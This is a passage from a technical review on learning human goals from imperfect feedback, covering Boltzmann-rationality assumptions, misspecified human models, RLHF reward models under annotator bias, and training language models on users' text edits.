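| 0 | 20% | 0% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 1 (true) | 20% | 25% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 19% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 26% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 35% | 78% |

Under the Boltzmann model with any β above zero, the true value becomes less probable than it was at the start, so the learner would have done better to ignore the walker. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 could also do worse than one that kept its initial beliefs.

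In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The mug example is similar. If the person's true gain is 0.3, a robot that assumes any gain between about 0.18 and 1 gets closer to the ideal after one correction than a robot that assumes corrections are exact.

Surprisingly, biased people can be better teachers than rational ones. In small random worlds, Chan and colleagues found that every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which a learner with the right model inferred the goal better than from a rational person. They compared each bias at its best strength, though, and many other strengths made inference worse.

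They found the same in a driving simulation, where the learner had to work out which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up speed. They scored it by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Lower is better, and giving all four weights equal probability scores 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four weights, and the learner scored 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner then scored 0.690, about what it would get by narrowing the four weights down to two.

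Undercorrection could be informative for the same reason. Someone who doesn't mind effort fixes every feature completely, including those they hardly care about. For someone who does mind effort, the gain on a feature is w/(w + λ) if its remaining error counts w times as much as in the basic effort model. With λ = 1, they remove 50% of the error in a feature with w = 1 and 75% in one with w = 3. A learner that knew λ and the person's ideal could infer from these differences how much each feature matters. A learner that assumed exact corrections would miss this information and also get the ideal wrong.

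### Overestimating how reliable people are

A designer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still has to choose β. Many learners simply use β = 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low.

The earlier example of a person who prefers a low path for the mug to a high one shows why. These are the learner's average log losses after it sees one choice, where 0.69 is the score for learning nothing:

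| | Learner assumes β = 0.5 | Learner assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's true β is 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| Person's true β is 5 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

A learner that underestimates a reliable person's rationality loses some information but still improves on its starting point, whereas one that overestimates an unreliable person's rationality ends up far worse than if it had learned nothing. This is because the unreliable person picks the high path 38% of the time, which makes the learner 99.3% sure of the wrong goal. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the probability the learner's model gives to that choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

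They also offer a proof that underestimating β is harmless when the person always chooses the best option, because the true reward function remains a most likely one at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the result doesn't hold in general. If someone picks the low path, which is truly worth 1 point, a reward function that gives it 2 points assigns that choice a higher probability than the true one does (88% against 73% at β = 1). In their simulations, underestimating β hardly affected the learner's performance but made the inferred reward values less accurate.

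β can also be measured instead of guessed. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known goal, found the β that best explained their feedback, and used that β to infer other goals. The learner had to infer the value of each tile colour in a 10 × 10 grid. They tested demonstrations, comparisons and "e-stops", in which the person halts the robot partway through its path, but not corrections.

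When the simulated people really were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The fitted β also helped with demonstrations from people who were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment. A regret of 0 means the best possible behaviour, and 1 means random behaviour. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

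Fitting β did not help with optimistic people. The best β varied from goal to goal, so a value measured on one goal didn't carry over to others. When people were strongly optimistic, every candidate goal explained their behaviour about equally badly, and no value of β distinguished the right one.

In a user study, seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons for goals that the researchers assigned. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard to give. The game moved six steps a second, and the player's piece kept sliding if they didn't press a key. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001), since a learner that overestimates how reliable people's demonstrations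 are will keep requesting them.

Fitting β would delay the problem caused by corrections that stop short, but would not solve it. Suppose the person in the mug example always stops at 17 cm instead of 10 cm. If the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal and the learner considers every height an option, the Boltzmann model is a bell curve around the ideal with a standard deviation of 1/√(2β). Under the best fit, the regular 7 cm shortfall counts as random scatter of 7 cm, which gives β ≈ 0.01.

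After one correction, the learner estimates 17 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, which is reasonable given the evidence. After 100 corrections from the same starting height, it still estimates 17 cm, but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.7 cm, so the true ideal is ten standard deviations away. With β = 1, the learner would have been this overconfident after a single correction.

### When small modelling errors stay small

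No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads a machine to learn a slightly wrong goal or a completely wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that both can happen.

π*(a | s; θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in state s. The person's true goal is θ*. The learner assumes a different model, π̃, and picks the goal θ̃ that makes the observed demonstrations most probable under that model. The distance between the two models is their *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

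The first theorem is the bad news. It applies whenever actions are continuous, such as the force of a push. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and for every goal, and yet

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The maximum covers all pairs of possible goals, so the squared error is more than half the largest it could be.

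The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that under one goal they strongly favour the exact actions in the demonstrations. In the paper's example, actions and goals both lie between 0 and 1, and a higher goal normally means higher actions. But if the person's goal is almost 0, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. Given an action of 1, the learner infers a goal near 1 when the true goal is almost 0.

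The interval has to be extremely narrow to keep the divergence small. If it is a trillionth wide, fewer than one in a thousand of the person's choices will fall in it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real people don't have isolated spikes of preference that happen to match the data.

Their second theorem rules these spikes out and gives a much better result:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

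The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred goal. The right side is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, taken only over the states the person visits and only for their true goal. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The theorem requires that a single goal explain the data best under the correct model of the person, and that both π* and π̃ be *strongly log-concave* in the goal. Strongly log-concave means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it therefore can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the second condition, in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

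They didn't consider corrections, but it is possible to check whether undercorrection meets the conditions. Suppose the person has a constant gain g and their hand scatters around the intended stopping point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The log-probability of a correction is then a downward parabola in the ideal height, with a curvature of g². Both conditions hold. With a true gain of 0.3 and a mug 10 cm too high, the theorem gives these limits:

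| Gain the learner assumes | KL divergence | Largest error the theorem allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 23.3 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 cm | 2.5 cm |

So a better model of undercorrection leads to a better estimate of the goal. But the theorem guarantees little for a learner that ignores undercorrection altogether, because its model is more than slightly wrong. The limit also loosens as the gain g falls, since c is g² here.

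Correction thresholds violate the conditions. Silence is equally probable for every ideal within the threshold, so its log-probability is flat there and c is zero. A learner that sees only silence also has no single best-fitting goal, even if it knows the threshold exactly.

Hong and colleagues tested the second theorem with simulated biases in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Small modelling errors led to small errors in the inferred goal. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate the group and gave the learner a series of models that mixed this program with a near-optimal player. The more weight a model gave to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was.

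This test was an easy one for the theorem because every step in the series moved the model directly towards the behaviour that generated the data. But a designer who adds a new bias to a model may fix one mistake and introduce another.

The results are consistent with those of Chan and colleagues. A walker who can't see the larger reward behaves very differently from a Boltzmann-rational one, so the theorem allows a large error.

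### Goals the learner can't represent

All these studies assume that the person's true goal is among those the learner considers. But a robot may lack a feature that the person cares about. Suppose it tracks the cup's height and angle but not its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the push also moves the cup a little closer to the table. The robot then learns to carry cups lower, because height is the only feature it tracks that changed.

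Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with physical corrections. Their method tests whether a push makes sense as an attempt to change the features the robot knows. It first calculates u*, the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. It then compares this with the actual push, u_H:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

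Here k is the number of joints the person can push on, which is seven in the experiments. If someone wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, little of their effort is wasted and β̂ is high. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low. With invented numbers, a push with a squared effort of 10 gives β̂ = 3.5 if the gentlest push with the same effect has a squared effort of 9, but only 0.44 if that push has a squared effort of 2.

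The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction was *relevant*, meaning that the person was trying to change a feature in the robot's model. The robot applies the usual update for physical corrections when this probability is close to 1, and hardly changes its weights when it is close to 0.

To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a specific feature of a robot arm's motion. They then calculated β̂ twice, once with that feature in the robot's model and once without it. β̂ was significantly higher with the feature included (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model still noticeably changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up goals nobody intended.

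Twelve people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. The new method led to significantly lower regret than the usual update in those tasks (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference in the others. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the approach to demonstrations, where it also lowers the robot's confidence when none of its candidate goals explains what the person did.

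However, the method can't detect undercorrection. Someone who pushes the cup straight down but stops halfway has used the least possible effort for the change they made, so the robot treats the push as completely reliable. The formula also gives smaller pushes a higher β̂. If a person pushes half as hard in the same slightly wrong direction, the wasted effort falls to about a quarter and β̂ is four times as high.

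A low β̂ also doesn't show why a push was inefficient. The person may care about a missing feature, or they may be clumsy. Learning less is sensible in both cases, but the robot needs a new feature only in the first.

### Reward models for language models

These results came from small tasks, but the same assumption is central to how developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give responses scores that predict people's choices. The usual formula for predicting these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is Boltzmann rationality with two options.

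Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, called for models that vary with the person, the context and the stage of the interaction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still modelled several kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices. One attraction of this assumption is that it allows guarantees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers how to infer the goal of someone who is still learning a task. There is a general limit on the error in the inferred rewards if the person is Boltzmann-rational, but not if their choices merely approach the best ones over time, because their behaviour may then provide too little information about how they rank the worse options.

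Comparisons can also depart from the formula when people judge something other than total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people's choices between short clips of behaviour depend more on how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour than on how much reward it collects.

The most direct recent test confirms that no single β can correct for a shared bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained reward models on the annotators' comparisons, and used the reward models to train a language model.

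| | Share of unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Language model before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a single β for all comparisons | About 2% |
| Trained with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6% |

They tried single values of β from 0.1 to 1 and got almost identical results, because changing β changes the size of the gap between two answers' scores but not which answer scores higher. If people choose the biased answer 75% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring that answer higher by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the side of a low β therefore limits overconfidence, but it doesn't correct the reward model when most people make the same mistake.

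In the successful version, another language model judged how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and suspicious choices got a lower β. With three biased choices for every unbiased one, the unbiased answer wins only if a biased choice gets, on average, less than a third of the weight of an unbiased one, which depends on how well the judge recognises bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for every kind of bias that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, but by no more than 1 point for the four kinds it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds that the judge got backwards and reverse its scores for them. No real annotators took part, so it isn't clear how well a judge would recognise their biases.

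Varying β can also cause errors that no shared bias explains. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that some differences between responses are easy to notice and others are hidden, so β varies from pair to pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's advantages over both are subtle:

| Comparison | Share of people who choose the better response |
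|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority picks the better option in every comparison. But a reward model that assumes the same β for every comparison, trained on equal numbers of each, ranks B above A because it treats B's large win over C as evidence that B is very good and A's narrow wins as evidence that A is only slightly better than the others. More data of the same kind would not change the ranking.

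Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous responses from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the strengths of preference around any loop of models would cancel out, apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part that didn't cancel was 4.2% of the total variation, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). So a single score doesn't fully explain the votes, although it comes close. But the votes mix different people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern even if β never varies.

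## Learning from edits to text

When someone asks a language model for an e-mail, fixes the draft and sends it, the software can keep both versions. Edits are easy to collect this way because people produce them while doing their own work. Developers can train a model on these edits in several ways, and the same editing habit can cause a different error in each.

### One e-mail, three uses

Tom asks an assistant to reschedule a meeting, and it drafts this:

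> Dear Maria, I hope this message finds you well. Could we move Thursday's meeting to Friday? Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions. Kind regards, Tom

Ideally, Tom would send this:

> Hi Maria, could we move Thursday's meeting to Friday? Tom

The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of words someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Here it is 20, ignoring punctuation and capitals. But Tom is busy, so he deletes only "I hope this message finds you well" and sends the rest. He has made 7 of the 20 changes, so his correction gain is 0.35.

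The developer can first use this edit as a target, training the model to make the edited e-mail more probable. This is called *supervised fine-tuning* or imitation, and it is what the copying learner does. The model learns to drop the opening pleasantry, but it also learns to write "Dear", "Please do not hesitate" and "Kind regards", which Tom would rather not see.

The second use is as a preference, with the edited e-mail as the better half of a pair. A common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), minimises

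−log σ(τ · [log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))])

Here y is the draft and y′ is the edited version. π is the probability the model in training gives a text, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ (tau) controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive word. Both e-mails begin "Dear Maria", so those words contribute equally to both halves and cancel out. Leaving "Dear" unchanged therefore doesn't count as Tom approving it. Unchanged words after the first edit don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it.

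The third use is as a penalty equal to the edit distance. The developer trains a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then trains the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted penalty. Tom's draft gets a penalty of 7 when it should get 20. If he always made 35% of the necessary changes, the learner would still rank his drafts correctly. But edit distance measures the amount of text changed, not the importance of the change. If the draft had named the wrong day, fixing it would have added only 1 to the penalty, so the learner would penalize that mistake less than the pleasantry.

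| What Tom does | E-mail as target | E-mail as preference | Edit distance as cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short | The model also learns the faults he left | The model learns mainly from the fault he removed | The draft looks better than it was |
| Needlessly changes "Kind regards" to "Best wishes" | The model learns to write "Best wishes" | The model learns that "Best wishes" is better | An acceptable closing costs 2 |
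| Changes nothing because the draft is good enough | The model learns the whole draft as ideal | The model learns nothing | The draft gets a perfect score |

Needless changes can cancel out in preference data if people make them equally often in both directions, but they never cancel out in edit distances, which can't be negative. When Tom changes nothing, the two halves of the DPO formula are identical whatever the model does, so the pair has no effect on training. Preference training therefore avoids treating every unedited draft as approved, but it also learns nothing from the unedited drafts that Tom did like.

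### Describing a preference in words

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier approach that did not change the model's weights. A language model compared each draft with its edited version and described the user's preference in a short phrase, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new task, the system retrieved the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks, merged them and added the result to the assistant's instructions. A user can read such a description and correct it directly. If the user had edited a draft very little, the system kept the description it had used to write that draft, so it treated a light edit as confirmation.

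The language model GPT-4 simulated the users, using a hidden list of preferences for each type of document. Across 200 tasks, the method reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for e-mails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

A falling edit distance is weak evidence that a system has found the right goal. On e-mails, the version of the system that needed the least editing produced a description of the user's preferences that was closer to the correct list than to three others only 36% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. Another version scored 49% but needed about 50% more editing. The four lists overlap, so a partly wrong description may still produce an acceptable e-mail.

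### Are edits reliable "by construction"?

Professional translators often correct machine translations before publication, a practice called *post-editing*. Developers had usually kept the corrected version as a training target and discarded the machine's version. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping both as a preference pair.

They argue that preferences from post-edits are reliable "by construction". In ordinary preference data, a person compares two finished translations, and choosing the better one can be hard when both are plausible. A post-editor writes the second translation to improve on the first, so the preference exists before the second text does.

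This shows that the editor meant to improve the text, but not that they succeeded. In the emissions experiment, people also meant to improve the values they changed, but some of those values were already right. The argument also doesn't show that the editor got everything they wanted. Tom's edited e-mail is better than the draft but still 13 words away from the one he would ideally send.

The scores in the study fit the weaker claim. On an automatic quality measure with a maximum of 100, the German machine translations scored 94.5 and the post-edits 97.0. For Russian, the scores were 91.4 and 93.8. The post-edits were better on average, though averages can't show that every edit helped. The best of the trained models scored 97.6 for German and 94.8 for Russian, higher than the post-edits. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers used a closely related measure to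 decide when to stop training.

Training the model to imitate the post-edits alone also made the machine's faulty translations more probable, although they weren't in the data for that training. Berger and colleagues attribute this to how similar the two versions are. In Russian, the faulty versions gained more probability than the corrected ones. The share of edited test pairs in which the model found the post-edit more probable fell from 59.5% to 57.2%, a change small enough to be chance. It rose to 68.4% when the researchers followed imitation with training that combined imitation and preferences. This sequence also produced the best translations.

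The editors had left 57% of the Russian training translations unchanged, compared with 6% of the German ones. More than half of the Russian "corrections" the model imitated were therefore unedited machine output, which may have contributed to the side effect.

### A theory of the three signals

The most systematic account comes from Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They analyse all three uses together and prove how well each can work. The aim is to minimise the expected edit distance, plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal assistant then writes a response y with probability

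π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/τ)

where c(y) is the edit distance that the user's changes to y would produce on average. This definition already includes the user's habits. If Tom never bothers to change "Dear", then "Dear" costs nothing, and the ideal assistant has no reason to avoid it.

The theory makes two assumptions about the user. The first is a *balance equation*:

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

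q(y′ | y) is the probability that the user turns y into y′. If the ideal assistant would write the "Hi" version four times as often as the "Dear" version, the user must be four times as likely to change "Dear" to "Hi" as the reverse. The second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ (gamma) of turning it into the single best response.

The balance equation makes edits usable as preferences. A pair can arise in two ways: the model writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y. Comparing the probabilities of these two events, and substituting the balance equation, gives

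P(y′ is the edited version) = σ((c(y) − c(y′))/τ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, so under these assumptions the standard method for learning from preferences also works on edits.

For imitation, the user's thoroughness sets a limit that more data can't remove:

distance from ideal after training ≤ sampling error + (1 − γ) × distance from ideal before training

"Distance" here measures how much two models' probabilities for the possible responses differ. With γ = 0.3, up to 70% of the original distance may remain, as it did for a program trained once on outlines that physicians had corrected with a gain of 0.3. Misra and colleagues also prove that the distance keeps shrinking if the developer repeatedly collects edits of the newest model's drafts and retrains on them. The mug's height converged in the same way.

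The limit for preference training doesn't contain γ. It depends on coverage, meaning whether the pairs include the differences the model has to learn. Training on costs doesn't need the balance equation, but it works best when a simple formula can predict the cost and the original model already writes good responses reasonably often. Imitation is better suited to thorough editors or a model that is already nearly right.

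Only some of the biases in human corrections fit these assumptions. For example, a user who leaves a random 70% of drafts alone and replaces the rest with what the ideal assistant would have written satisfies the balance equation. Imitation leaves the model 70% as far from the ideal as before, while preference training learns only from the replaced drafts.

If Tom always deletes pleasantries but never touches a greeting, he has no chance of turning a draft that begins "Dear" into his ideal e-mail, so γ is zero. The limit on imitation then guarantees no improvement, and the preference data contain no comparison between "Dear" and "Hi", however many e-mails he edits. A correction threshold also makes γ zero for the drafts he leaves uncorrected. To show that their assumptions can hold, Misra and colleagues construct a user who, unlike an anchored one, chooses the final text with the same probabilities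 whatever the draft was.

### Testing the trade-offs

The experiments used the summary and e-mail tasks from Gao and colleagues, with a new language model as the simulated user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on a hidden list. A "weak" user edited each draft to satisfy only some of the preferences, chosen at random each time. This is a rare attempt to simulate undercorrection in text. The researchers trained a small model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited e-mails from one kind of user. They then tested it on 200 new tasks with the strong user, regardless of which user had made the training edits.

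They also tried two ways of combining signals. One adds the imitation and preference formulas together during training. The other trains three models separately (imitation, preference and the sum of both) and switches between them during the test, gradually favouring the one whose drafts need the least editing. They didn't test learning from costs, because their version was too hard to implement.

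The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | E-mails, strong user | E-mails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sum of both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

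Partial editing hurt imitation, as the theory predicts. On summaries, imitating the strong user reduced editing by 43%, while imitating the weak user barely reduced it. Preference training on e-mails worked equally well with either user.

The theory doesn't explain why preference training on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. Adding imitation made a large difference on summaries.

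Misra and colleagues favour switching because its largest gap from the best method in any of the four settings was smaller than any other method's. But that gap was 0.159, barely smaller than the sum's 0.161. The sum did better than switching in three of the four settings, and preferences alone had the lowest average cost on e-mails with both users. Switching is more useful as a safeguard when a developer doesn't know how thoroughly people edit.

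### Does needing the result make people edit well?

Misra and colleagues assume that edits from real use are reasonably good because users have a stake in the result. But they acknowledge that a user may only partly improve a draft, which is one reason they consider preferences.

People with a stake in the outcome have a reason to fix whatever would cause trouble, but they may leave harmless errors alone. Tom will correct the wrong day, because otherwise Maria will miss the meeting, but he can leave "Dear Maria" without doing any harm. The London radiotherapy staff likewise stopped adjusting parts of an outline that wouldn't affect the treatment. A stake may not prevent anchoring either, since people were satisfied with edited wedding vows that were still closer to the model's style than to their own.

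The assumption is more convincing as a comparison with hired editors, who have no use for the finished text. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built a dataset of 14,461 edited responses from language models. One group of annotators wrote feedback on each response, and another group edited the response to follow it. Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected samples of these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. They attribute this to effort, since an editor who notices a serious problem then has to fix it.

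The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same responses lengthened them by 33. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that editors preferred deleting because it is easier than writing. Edit distance doesn't reflect this difference, because it treats deleting a word and adding one as equal work.

### Edited responses in large-scale training

The NVIDIA team used the good edits as targets to train a model that revises responses according to feedback. The human editors had changed every response in the data, yet the trained model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. The researchers suspect that the model learned to copy as a shortcut, because editors keep most of the original words and an exact copy therefore matches most of the target.

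They used preferences to stop the editing model from copying responses unchanged. They trained a reward model to rank a good edit above both a bad edit and an unchanged response, then used its scores to train the editing model further. On a benchmark of difficult questions, the full system's score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error.

The team also didn't send responses for editing if most annotators had rated them perfect, because they needed no changes, or not helpful at all, because they needed rewriting from scratch. A model trained on these edits therefore gets few examples of when to leave a text alone or start again.

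The effects of instructions to annotators can also be mistaken for preferences. Edits to programming answers added 782 characters on average, about a third of the original length. The researchers think editors were adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. But the researchers had encouraged the people writing feedback to consider whether the code had enough comments, so a model that learns to write longer answers may be learning to follow the guidelines rather than annotators' own preferences.

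Meta used edits to Llama 3's responses mainly as preference data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose the better of two responses and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Meta trained its reward model on the ranking edited > chosen > rejected. This assumes that editing improved the response, but not that the edited response was ideal. When training the language model, Meta added a small term to the preference formula for imitating the preferred responses, partly to stop them from becoming less probable.

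When Meta collected conversations in which its model used tools such as a search engine, annotators edited a message only if both of the model's options had major problems. The chosen or edited message then became part of the conversation. Because the instructions set this threshold, a minor fault left in a message is not evidence of what the annotator wanted. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to edit, but this also gave them a more convincing draft to anchor on.

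What a model learns from edits can also depend on whose drafts people edited. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that its reward model for writing quality matched experts' preferences best for fiction and for text by GPT-4o. Most of the reward model's training samples were fiction, and none came from Llama, the other language model in the test.

### What simulated editors leave out

Simulated editors make experiments cheap and repeatable, and the researcher knows exactly which preferences they are meant to follow. But their errors differ from people's. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to revise a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already satisfied every preference, so they had to add a separate step to check first whether the draft was acceptable.

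In the same study, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a stated preference. Some summaries came from the learning system and others from an assistant that knew the preference. People left 60% of the learning system's summaries unchanged, and their edits to the rest totaled an edit distance of 211. If the system wrote half of the 20, that is about 21 per summary, compared with about 165 when GPT-4 did the editing. The sample is tiny, and the gap could mean that people corrected too little, that GPT-4 rewrote too much, or both. Either way, a learner tuned on GPT-4's edits would be tuned to much larger changes than these people made.

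The simulated users also had their preferences restated in every request, so the drafts were unlikely to change what they wanted. They didn't get tired over 200 tasks, and deleting a sentence was no easier for them than restructuring a page.

Even the weak user lacks an important human bias, the tendency to make the easiest changes, because it chooses at random which preferences to act on. Suppose someone has five preferences and acts on two in each edit. If the choice is random, each preference appears in 40% of edits, so all five will appear given enough data. If the person always makes the two easiest changes, the other three preferences never appear, even though the amount of editing is the same. Misra and colleagues suggest applying their methods to coding agents and running a human study in future work, but they did neither, so it isn't known whether their methods would work with an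 editor who always skips the harder changes.

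## Telling a bias from a preference

An assistant has drafted hundreds of e-mails for someone, all beginning with "Dear". The person edits many of the drafts but never changes the greeting. Perhaps they like formal greetings, or perhaps they prefer "Hi" but can't be bothered to change it. Or perhaps they would have written "Hi" on a blank page, but "Dear" looks right to them once they have seen it.

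The edits are identical in all three cases, but the goals differ. The assistant should keep "Dear" for someone who likes it and switch to "Hi" for someone who can't be bothered to change it. People could disagree about what it should write for someone whose judgement the draft has changed. Another hundred e-mails won't help distinguish the cases, because a program that predicts the person will leave the greeting alone will be right every time, whatever the reason.

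### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. The result is a *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The learner has to work backwards from π to R. The argument has four steps:

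1. Behaviour depends on a goal and a planner, and the learner observes neither.
2. With the right planner, any goal fits any behaviour.
3. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

To make the case as strong as possible, they assume that the learner already knows π perfectly. In the e-mail example, the learner would know every edit the person would make to any draft, so it would have nothing left to observe.

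The second step holds because any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so behaviour rules out no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine in this position has no safe option, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. They then give three explanations that a programmer could build from π with a few extra lines of code:

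| What the person wants | How the person decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They edit by reflex, without regard to any goal |
| To make exactly the edits they make | They always do what they want most |
| To avoid exactly the edits they make | They always do what they want least |

Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, π, so none can be much shorter than these. Even the true explanation is about as long as one in which the person has exactly the opposite goal and pursues it in exactly the opposite way.

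The fourth step is a conjecture. A reasonable account of someone's biases has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such an account contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

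People really do have goals and biases, so the shortest program for their behaviour may well include them. But the opposite of the true explanation would be just as short, so length would still give the learner no reason to choose the true one.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. One could also reverse a sign in a law of physics and reverse it again wherever the law is applied, yet nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics. Both versions of the law make the same predictions, which is all a physicist needs, but a machine that acts on the inferred goal will do opposite things depending on which of the two explanations of a person it adopts. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people here to satisfy them, not to predict what they will do.

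*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* reports an experiment in which a neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around small grid worlds. When the network started with no assumptions about the planner, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new layouts 72% of the time, compared with 64% or less for every other method. But a machine that pursued the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was possible, because those rewards fitted the behaviour only in combination with the planner the network had learned.

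### How much a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, but they think a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. It can't get these from observation, though a few may be enough.

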